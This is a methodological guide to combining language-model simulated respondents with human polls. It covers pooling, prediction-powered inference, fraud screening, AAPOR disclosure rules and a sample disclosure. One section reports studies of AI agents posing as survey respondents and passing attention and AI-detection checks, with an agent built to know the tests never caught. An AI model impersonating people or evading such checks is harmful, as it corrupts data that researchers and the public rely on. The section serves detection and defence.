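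The square-root rule also works with blocks of related questions. When Ye and Yoganarasimhan used predicted variances to allocate respondents to 14 blocks, they achieved 95% of the possible gain, compared with 79% when allocating to single questions, because errors on individual questions partly cancelled out.

A pollster who has to cut questions should keep at least one from each set of similar items, such as ratings of several politicians, since a real answer to one helps most in predicting the others. Bang and colleagues also tested a simple rule for choosing ten questions to ask. It measures how many distinctive words each pair of questions shares, then picks questions one at a time so that every question in the survey is as similar as possible to one of the ten. For five of the six simulators, the rule reduced the squared error on the remaining questions by 10% to 24% compared with random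 choices. Using only 100 respondents for each question in the prompt, instead of the full poll, reduced the worth of Claude Fable 5.2's predictions only slightly, from 54 people to 50.

### When the human sample is wrong

All these calculations assume that the human answers are right apart from sampling error. Suppose the people who respond are 5 points more favorable to a policy than the population, for reasons that neither the survey weights nor the simulator's profiles capture. Prediction-powered estimates will then be 5 points too high on average, whatever the tuning weight. Pooling 100 interviews with a prediction worth 25 interviews passes on 80% of the bias, or 4 points, and adds a fifth of the model's error. Krsteski and colleagues warn that correcting with unrepresentative answers can also increase errors for small groups, by pulling their estimates toward the majority's pattern.

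Money can therefore be better spent on reaching reluctant people than on additional interviews. On an evenly split question, reducing a sample from 1,000 people to 800 raises the variance from 2.5 squared percentage points to 3.1. If the savings pay for follow-up letters and calls that reduce a 3-point bias to 2.8 points, the total error falls.

Fraud has a similar effect. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) analyzed a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Before any screening, 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, some about rare experiences. Among those who claimed to be Hispanic, 13% did. In an earlier Pew study with a similar test, the rate was 8% in opt-in samples and 1% to 2% in probability panels.

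If 7% of a sample says yes to everything, a question on which half the public would say yes comes out at 53.5%, and a behavior with a true rate of 3% comes out at 9.8%. A simulator might predict the 3% correctly, but prediction-powered inference would wrongly adjust it to 9.8%.

Mercer compared three ways of removing these respondents:

| Screening method | Share of respondents removed | Yes to 10 or more questions, among those left |
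|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% |
| Automated check before the survey | 48% | 2% |
| Matching to a voter file | 64% | 12% |

The trap questions asked about things that almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% claimed to have done. The table overstates how well these questions work, because removing people who say yes naturally leaves few of them in the sample. The questions did less well on a separate test, lowering the share of irrelevant, nonsensical or apparently AI-written answers to an open question from 12% to 7%. The automated check lowered that share to 5% but removed almost half the sample.

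Voter-file matching backfired because many honest people didn't want to give their name and address. Only 3% of those who refused said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. All three methods also slightly increased the survey's overestimate of Democratic support in the 2024 election. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, so their false answers had been offsetting part of this overestimate.

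### Automated respondents

Some fraudulent respondents may be AI agents. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) described an agent that gave coherent answers to a survey and passed its checks for attention and for AI use. This proved that an agent could complete a survey, but it did not establish that agents were common among respondents. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) objected that an agent inside a managed panel would also need a credible account history and have to pass checks on its device and behavior. Two of the reply's five authors had ties to Prolific, which sells access to such a panel.

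The best measurements come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that separated the two groups. Of the in-person respondents, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the failure rate was lowest at Prolific (6%) and highest at Amazon's Mechanical Turk (41%), with the other five between 9% and 20%. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting text. The samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

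Agents working alone failed the tests every time if their designers didn't know what the tests were. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests was never caught, but completing each survey cost $6.23 and earned only $1. That loss will protect surveys less as agents become cheaper. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that designers can't prepare for them.

A study funded by Prolific found a much smaller problem. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The participants had high approval ratings from earlier work, which probably lowered the rate. Westwood pointed out that outsiders could not check Prolific's detection tool. Both studies found large differences between platforms, and Mechanical Turk was the worst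 in both.

People who get help from a chatbot are harder to classify. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, but the figure suggests that chatbot help may be far more common than fully automated responses.

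Automated answers are especially harmful in a sample used to correct a simulator, because they may agree with the simulator's predictions. If the simulator's estimate is 12 points too high and 20% of the "human" sample consists of agents that answer exactly as it predicts, the measured error is only 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points, so the corrected estimate is still 2.4 points too high. The agents also raise the correlation between predictions and answers, which makes the simulator look more useful than it is.

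### Probability and opt-in panels

Probability panels largely avoid organized fraud, but their interviews cost more. Suppose a budget pays for either 200 probability interviews or 1,000 opt-in ones. On an evenly split question, the sampling variances are 12.5 and 2.5 squared percentage points, respectively. If the probability sample is unbiased, the opt-in sample is more accurate as long as its bias is less than about 3.2 points in either direction.

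That may be realistic for presidential approval among all adults. It is much less likely for young adults or for rare attitudes and behaviors, such as support for political violence, where Pew Research Center reports serious errors in opt-in polls. For the behavior with a true rate of 3%, 200 probability interviews have a standard error of 1.2 points, while the opt-in sample with 7% of respondents who always answer yes is almost 7 points off.

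### A checklist for planning the interviews

1. Choose the panel before the simulator. Use a probability panel for rare behaviors, young adults and any result that must be right, and set aside money for reaching reluctant people.
2. Write the fraud checks and the rules for removing respondents before fieldwork. Combine several checks, and apply them before measuring the simulator's error.
3. Reserve full human samples for the most important questions and for populations that the simulator predicts poorly.
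4. Look for recent results on the remaining questions, and give fewer interviews to those that have them.
5. Ask people every remaining question, even if each gets only a small sample. If the questionnaire is too long, split it at random.
6. Estimate each question's leftover variance from past surveys and divide the interviews by the square-root rule, with a minimum for every question. If the variances are similar, divide them equally.
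7. If some questions must go, keep at least one from each set of similar items.
8. Train the simulator on old surveys where possible. If it must learn from the new answers, use cross-fitting or keep most of them for correction.

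## Deciding between supplement and substitute, and reporting the choice

Several companies now sell estimates of public opinion without conducting new interviews. They include Aaru, a start-up recently valued at $1 billion, and Electric Twin, whose simulated audience gave results within the range of seven online samples on most questions. Whether a client should buy such an estimate depends on its accuracy and on why the client wants a survey.

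### The case for doing without people

The most obvious argument for simulated respondents is price. In an article for The Conversation, Ambuj Tewari, a statistician at the University of Michigan, cites a provider that charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. In *Predicting Political Outcomes*, which introduces Civly's "synthetic polling", dbarkhuff writes that ordinary polls are also slow and increasingly unavailable in many congressional districts. In *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article from the election-analysis site Silver Bulletin, Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink claims greater accuracy as well: "We are significantly faster and cheaper than traditional polling, and still more accurate."

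A simulated poll is faster and cheaper than a poll of 1,000 people, but it is also less accurate. The best model that Bang and colleagues tested was about as accurate on new questions as 49 random respondents, who would cost about $1,000 to $1,500 to interview at $20 to $30 each. Human answers can also cost far less. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, describe paying an online platform $900 for 600 interviews, although they thought the data looked poor and that other providers would charge at least ten times as much. Simulation saves a lot of money mainly when someone wants rough answers to hundreds of questions at different times, each of which would otherwise need its own small poll.

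Advocates also point to falling response rates. If only 3% of the people a pollster tries to recruit end up answering, the poll itself depends heavily on assumptions about the rest. But a simulator has no special access to the people who don't answer. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force of survey researchers suggests that simulated answers are probably least accurate for the populations that cost most to reach. Those are also the populations where simulation would save the most money.

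Fink's claim of greater accuracy has little public support. On the eve of the 2024 election, Aaru's model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, but she lost all four. The polls were close too, and Aaru's 50.5% chance of a Harris win was near Silver Bulletin's 48.2%, so the election is weak evidence either way. A later report by Aaru and the consultancy EY gave two examples of a simulation coming closer to a real-world benchmark than a survey did, but Aaru had not made those predictions in advance.

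Ben Warner of Electric Twin argues more convincingly that the failure of a simple academic simulator doesn't prove that an expensive commercial one will fail. Electric Twin averages several predictions for each simulated person, using different models and prompts, and draws on its clients' data about the audience. *The Evolutionary Advance of Synthetic Respondents*, by the research consultancy Naxion, makes the related complaint that vendors seldom let outsiders test their products, so researchers build their own simulators, which are "almost preordained" to do badly. Naxion does not conclude that the commercial products are much better.

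A vendor could test its simulated respondents at little expense by saving its predictions for fifty questions before a human poll begins, as Verasight did for the Senate races. Until it does, a client has to rely on the published tests. In those tests, averaging several models improved accuracy little because the models shared most of their errors.

Warner's claims are more modest than Fink's. He compares simulation to a saw in a toolbox that already holds a hammer, and concedes that asking people how they will vote is probably more accurate than predicting it from other data. On this view, simulation is mostly an alternative to guesswork. A manager who would otherwise follow a hunch may do better with a prediction as good as a few dozen interviews, even if that prediction is sometimes badly wrong.

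### What goes wrong without human answers

A user of simulated results can't tell which ones are badly wrong. For Claude Fable 5.2, the worst-predicted tenth of questions accounted for half the total squared error, and nothing in the predictions reliably identified those questions.

A spot check of a small share of the questions measures how accurate a simulator is overall but leaves most of its mistakes uncorrected. Suppose a company simulates the answers to 50 questions, gets five badly wrong, and then asks real people ten of the questions, chosen at random. There is a 31% chance that the ten include none of the five bad ones. On average they include one, and the other four stay in the results.

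Changes of opinion are a particular problem for simulated respondents. In a comment in *AI polls are fake polls*, Nate Silver says a model would not detect a shift in the views of young Black men who voted for Trump, though he grants that it could make a reasonable estimate of what they would say. He argues that cheap AI makes original data more valuable, because rival campaigns can run the same model but can't see each other's interviews.

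Simulated results also pose a longer-term danger. Language models can predict opinion partly because pollsters have published so many results, and FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) warns of a feedback loop in which simulated results draw on polls that themselves contain simulated results. Suppose, as a simple illustration, that opinion shifts once by 10 points and each year's model predicts the figure published the year before. If the prediction makes up 20% of each new figure, the published result is 2 points off in the first year and 0.4 in the second. If it makes up 80%, the result is 8 points off in the first year and still about 5 in the third. With no human answers, the result stays 10 points off.

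News, social media and elections would carry some of the shift into real models' training data, so the last case is too pessimistic. One company that replaces one product survey also does no measurable harm to training data. The feedback loop therefore gives a single client little reason to pay for a poll, though it is a reason for the industry as a whole to keep interviewing people.

### Measurement, prediction and the public's voice

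The arguments so far would weaken if simulators became good enough. Another objection is that even a perfect prediction would not be a poll.

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) asks whether polls are measurements or forecasts. A forecast is about something that will become known later, such as a count of ballots, and forecasters can use whatever works. Many experts think election results can be predicted quite well from economic growth and presidential approval, without asking anyone how they will vote. A measurement has to be tied to something that exists now. Recht thinks language models are excellent at prediction, and cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomized trials with surprising accuracy. He is much less convinced that their answers measure anything.

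Recht also criticizes pollsters. He doubts that anyone has satisfactorily explained what it means to measure public opinion, and notes that pollsters already adjust their results with predictive models. When Pew's simulated and human answers disagreed, he asked why one should trust the online panel. This is a fair challenge, but it does little to justify simulation. If public opinion on zoning can only be defined as what people say when asked, then a simulator can only be checked against their answers.

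A practical way to distinguish a supplement from a substitute is to ask how far the estimate would move if opinion changed by 10 points and the model had no information about the change. The table shows this for the methods in the earlier examples, assuming that the people interviewed change their answers along with everyone else.

| Method | Average movement of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted poll | 10 points |
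| Prediction-powered inference | 10 points |
| 100 interviews pooled with a prediction worth 25 | 8 points |
| 25 members of a small group pooled with a prediction worth 163 | 1.3 points |
| Simulated answers alone | 0 points |

Prediction-powered inference responds fully to a change in opinion because its simulated part is a difference between two averages of predictions, which doesn't depend on what people now think. This makes it a supplement in the strict sense. Pooling is partly a substitute, and mostly a substitute for a small group. The fourth row assumes that only the group's opinion changes, so the overall result in the prompt doesn't reveal the change.

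In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?*, Courtney Kennedy accepts that AI may eventually imitate people's answers more accurately, but says the point of polling is to ask real people for their views, so that leaders learn what hardships people face and what they want from government. Pew therefore interviews only real people for its published findings and uses simulations, such as Smith's test of digital twins, only to learn about the method. FiftyPlusOne, which averages other firms' polls, cites the political scientist Sidney Verba's idea that surveys give everyone an equal chance to take part, as democracy ideally should.

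Other research organizations take similar positions. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* argues that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. NORC runs a large American probability panel and is also interested in supplementing it. Leah Christian of NORC co-wrote a talk at JSM (2026), a statistics conference, on integrating synthetic respondents with such panels. Verian, a research agency, says in *What is “Synthetic Sample”* that simulated answers cannot replace the legitimacy of human ones, especially in work that informs public policy. All of these organizations earn money from interviewing people, or depend on others who do, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

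The argument about voice also has a weakness, because almost nobody is asked in any particular poll, and people who are never polled gain nothing from someone else being asked. A poll does, however, let people say something nobody predicted. Natalie Jackson of the research firm GQR gives the example of people in Arizona and Nevada who voted both for Trump and for expanding abortion rights. The principle that people should speak for themselves matters most when a politician or newspaper will tell the country what it thinks, and matters little when a company is deciding which of thirty toothpaste flavors to develop.

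### AAPOR's rules

In June 2026, members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for American pollsters, amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) to cover simulated answers. The new definitions limit "participants" and "respondents" to human beings. Silicon samples, digital twins and the like don't count as participants, and researchers must identify their answers as AI-generated. Researchers should not use the words "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI, because those words imply that the data come primarily from people.

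A case earlier that year showed why this rule was needed. Axios reported findings about maternal health, including that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the "people" were Aaru's simulations. Readers could not tell from the original story that the percentages were predictions. Tangermann's *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?* recounts that Axios later added a note that Aaru is an "AI simulation research firm".

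AAPOR does not prohibit combining simulated and human answers. It requires researchers to disclose the following when they release results, whether to the public or to a private client:

- whether the sample came from random selection, volunteers, AI or a combination, with a clear statement to the reader if not everyone was human
- how they generated any simulated answers
- the number of human responses from each source
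- what AI did in collecting or processing the data, and how people checked its work
- the limitations of the research, including those of the AI tools

The code doesn't define "primarily". If simulated answers have 20% of the weight in an estimate, most of the information clearly came from people, but the estimate for a group of 25 in the table above is 87% prediction. It is safest to call the interviews a poll and the combined figure a model-assisted estimate. AAPOR does not certify anyone's competence, and a company that calls its simulations a poll may not care whether AAPOR objects.

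The task force behind Rothschild and colleagues' report, which AAPOR commissioned and released in May 2026, ranked the uses of AI in surveys by risk:

| Role of AI | Example | Risk | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Drafting and editing questions | Manageable | High |
| Briefer | Summarizing results | Manageable | Medium |
| Analyst | Coding open-ended answers | High | High |
| Data collector | Interviewing people or simulating their answers | High | Medium |
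| Workflow | Running most of the survey | Very high | Low |

The task force considered simulated answers the riskiest of the core tasks, because a researcher can read a draft questionnaire and fix it but can't inspect thousands of simulated answers and see which are wrong. Of the three uses it distinguished for simulated answers, testing a questionnaire before fieldwork carries the least risk, filling gaps in human data carries more, and replacing people altogether carries the most.

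The task force worries that a language model used to fill gaps may extrapolate beyond the human data in ways nobody can see. This concern applies strongly to a group with no respondents, but less to prediction-powered inference, because human answers correct the predictions. The task force's minimum disclosures are the tasks AI performed, the number of human respondents, and the checks people made. AAPOR then included all three in its amended code.

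### Simulated data and fake data

In 2026, AAPOR also issued two statements on poll fabrication, which is easy to confuse with simulation. The first came after Median Strategies admitted inventing results that Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass had shared as evidence of momentum, according to AP's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (2026). In August, AAPOR (2026) said the responses were "simply made up" and that nobody had answered any questions.

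On 21 October, AAPOR (2026) condemned another organization that had admitted the day before to producing fake polls. The date matches the admission by Wedgewood Polls, which *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026) describes in detail. The New York Times and Silver Bulletin had included Wedgewood's figures in their polling averages for months. Mallory McMorrow, a candidate in a Michigan Democratic primary, said donations "dried up" after a Wedgewood poll put McMorrow's support in single digits.

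Radcliffe and colleagues exposed Wedgewood by buying a real survey from the platform it claimed to have used. The respondent and interview numbers in Wedgewood's files did not follow the platform's pattern, and the raw sample matched the state's population suspiciously well. These clues indicate that the interviews never took place, but not whether a person or a language model invented the answers. AAPOR's objection would be the same in either case. Morris (2026) points out in *A troubling trend of fake polls* that AI tools have made it trivial to fabricate a poll's paperwork and detailed tables.

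An openly labeled simulation is not a fabrication in this sense, because its maker doesn't claim to have interviewed anyone. Without the label, a reader can't tell the two apart. Wedgewood also answered questions from FiftyPlusOne and the Times about its staff and methods before they used its numbers, so a methods statement is useful only if someone can check it against raw data.

### A decision procedure

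A researcher can decide how to use simulated answers by working through six steps, ideally before writing the questionnaire.

1. Decide whether anyone will present the result as what people think. If so, people have to answer that question.
2. Write down what will happen if the simulated answer is 20 points off. Simulated answers alone are acceptable only if the damage is small or if a later stage with real people would catch the mistake.
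3. Price the alternative. Multiply the number of respondents the simulator is worth by the cost of an interview. If the result is small compared with what is at stake, interview people.
4. Find the simulator's record on similar questions that were new to it. If there isn't one, give it no weight in any estimate.
5. Choose how to combine the answers. Use prediction-powered inference if there is a suitable auxiliary file and the estimate has to respond fully to changes in opinion. Consider pooling for a small, routine poll where some bias is tolerable.
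6. Fix the model version, the weight and the rule for dropping a bad prediction before seeing any human answers, and report the human-only estimate beside the combined one.

### Five uses

**Pretesting a questionnaire** is the easiest case. The researcher has a model fill in the questionnaire many times with different profiles, looks for broken skip patterns, loops and contradictory options, and can confirm each possible fault by reading the questionnaire. No simulated answer enters an estimate, so the simulator's bias doesn't matter much. But a model that almost never answers "don't know" is a poor guide to which questions will confuse people, and it doesn't get tired during a long questionnaire. The researcher still needs to interview a handful of people about how they understood each question.

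**Screening product ideas** also works well, as long as people make the final choice. Suppose a company has 30 ideas, uses a simulator to pick ten, and tests those on consumers. If the ideas' true scores follow a bell curve and the predictions correlate with them at 0.85, the best idea has a more than 95% chance of reaching the final ten. If the correlation is only 0.5, the chance is about 75%. The company may lose a good idea, but it won't launch a bad one based on the simulation alone. Simulation is less suitable for collecting ideas or complaints. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* compared AI-generated answers with a survey of 604 people and found that the AI-generated set supported the same conclusion but contained far fewer distinct answers.

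**A campaign's private research** calls for a mixture of simulated and human respondents. A simulator can choose which messages to test and may improve a model of who will turn out, a use that Warner recommends. It is a poor way to find out whether the candidate is winning. Verasight's simulations typically missed the margin in Senate races by 8 points. A campaign also mostly wants to know whether opinion has moved since last week, which a simulator can't detect on its own. Silver's advice to spend more on reaching hard-to-find voters, then use AI to analyze their answers, seems right. The campaign should also clearly label simulated results in its internal memos, because AAPOR's disclosure rules cover results released to a client and a leaked simulation can easily be mistaken for a new poll.

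**A published poll** needs human answers to every question it reports. In March 2026, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people. Silver Bulletin reports that even Warner did not find this very defensible. If the institute counted each agent as one person, the agents made up 23% of the estimate. By the pooling formula, giving the agents that much weight reduces the average error only if the simulator is more accurate than a random sample of about 49 people. The strongest model in Bang and colleagues' test of polls from the following autumn only just reached that level.

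Pooling can also make poll averages less accurate even when it improves each poll. Suppose ten pollsters each survey 100 people on a question that splits 60/40, and each pools the result with the same simulator, which is as accurate as a sample of 25 people. Pooling reduces each poll's typical error from 4.9 points to 4.4. But the simulator's error is the same in all ten polls, so averaging doesn't cancel it. The average of the pooled results has a typical error of 2.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the human results alone. This supports FiftyPlusOne's decision to exclude mixed samples as well as fully simulated ones. A pollster with 1,000 interviews has almost nothing to gain from pooling and should publish the human result as the headline.

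Official statistics, such as unemployment or disability rates, have to meet the strictest conditions because governments use them to allocate money and compare them over decades. Statisticians have long used models to produce estimates for small areas, but those models are usually regressions that outsiders can inspect. Commercial language models can change without notice, and the effect could be mistaken for a real change in the country. If a statistical office uses simulated answers at all, it should use them within prediction-powered inference, keep a fixed copy of the model, and publish the human-only series alongside. A conventional model will often work better than a language model, since official surveys usually have years of past answers to train it on.

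### A model disclosure

A good disclosure lets readers see what the result would be without the simulated respondents. It gives the human-only estimate first, then the simulator's prediction, then the weight of each in the combined estimate. For prediction-powered inference, the researcher would replace those two weights with the tuning weight and the gain in effective sample size.

In a hypothetical survey of a city's residents, weighting reduces 300 interviews to an effective sample size of 200. The pollster counts the model's prediction as 25 people, so the prediction gets 25/225 of the weight, or 11%.

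> Example Research interviewed 300 adults in Example City from 1 to 7 February 2027 for the Example Gazette, which paid for the study. It selected home addresses at random, invited residents by letter, and interviewed them online or by telephone in English and Spanish. Each person received $10. Example Research weighted the answers to match the city's adults on age, sex and education. It checked for duplicate and very fast responses and removed none. Based on human answers only, 52% of adults support the new bus line, with a margin of error of 6.9 points, including the effect of weighting. On 31 January, Example Research had a language model (Example Model, version 1.0) predict this percentage. The model could not search the web and was given no answers from this survey. It predicted 60%, a figure that did not come from people. The combined, model-assisted estimate is 53%, with human answers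 contributing 89% and the simulated prediction 11%. Before the interviews, Example Research decided to count the prediction as 25 people, based on the model's accuracy on 60 earlier questions about local services. The combined estimate's margin of error is 6.5 points if the model is as accurate on this question as it was on those. If the prediction is 20 points too high, the combined estimate will be about 2 points too high. The survey may miss people without a fixed address, and those who declined to take part may hold different views. The model may lack information about recent events in the city. Example Research has not tested it on separate neighborhoods or ethnic groups, so all results for groups use human answers only. Two researchers checked the calculations. The full questionnaire, the prompt, the model's output and the anonymized human answers are on Example Research's website.
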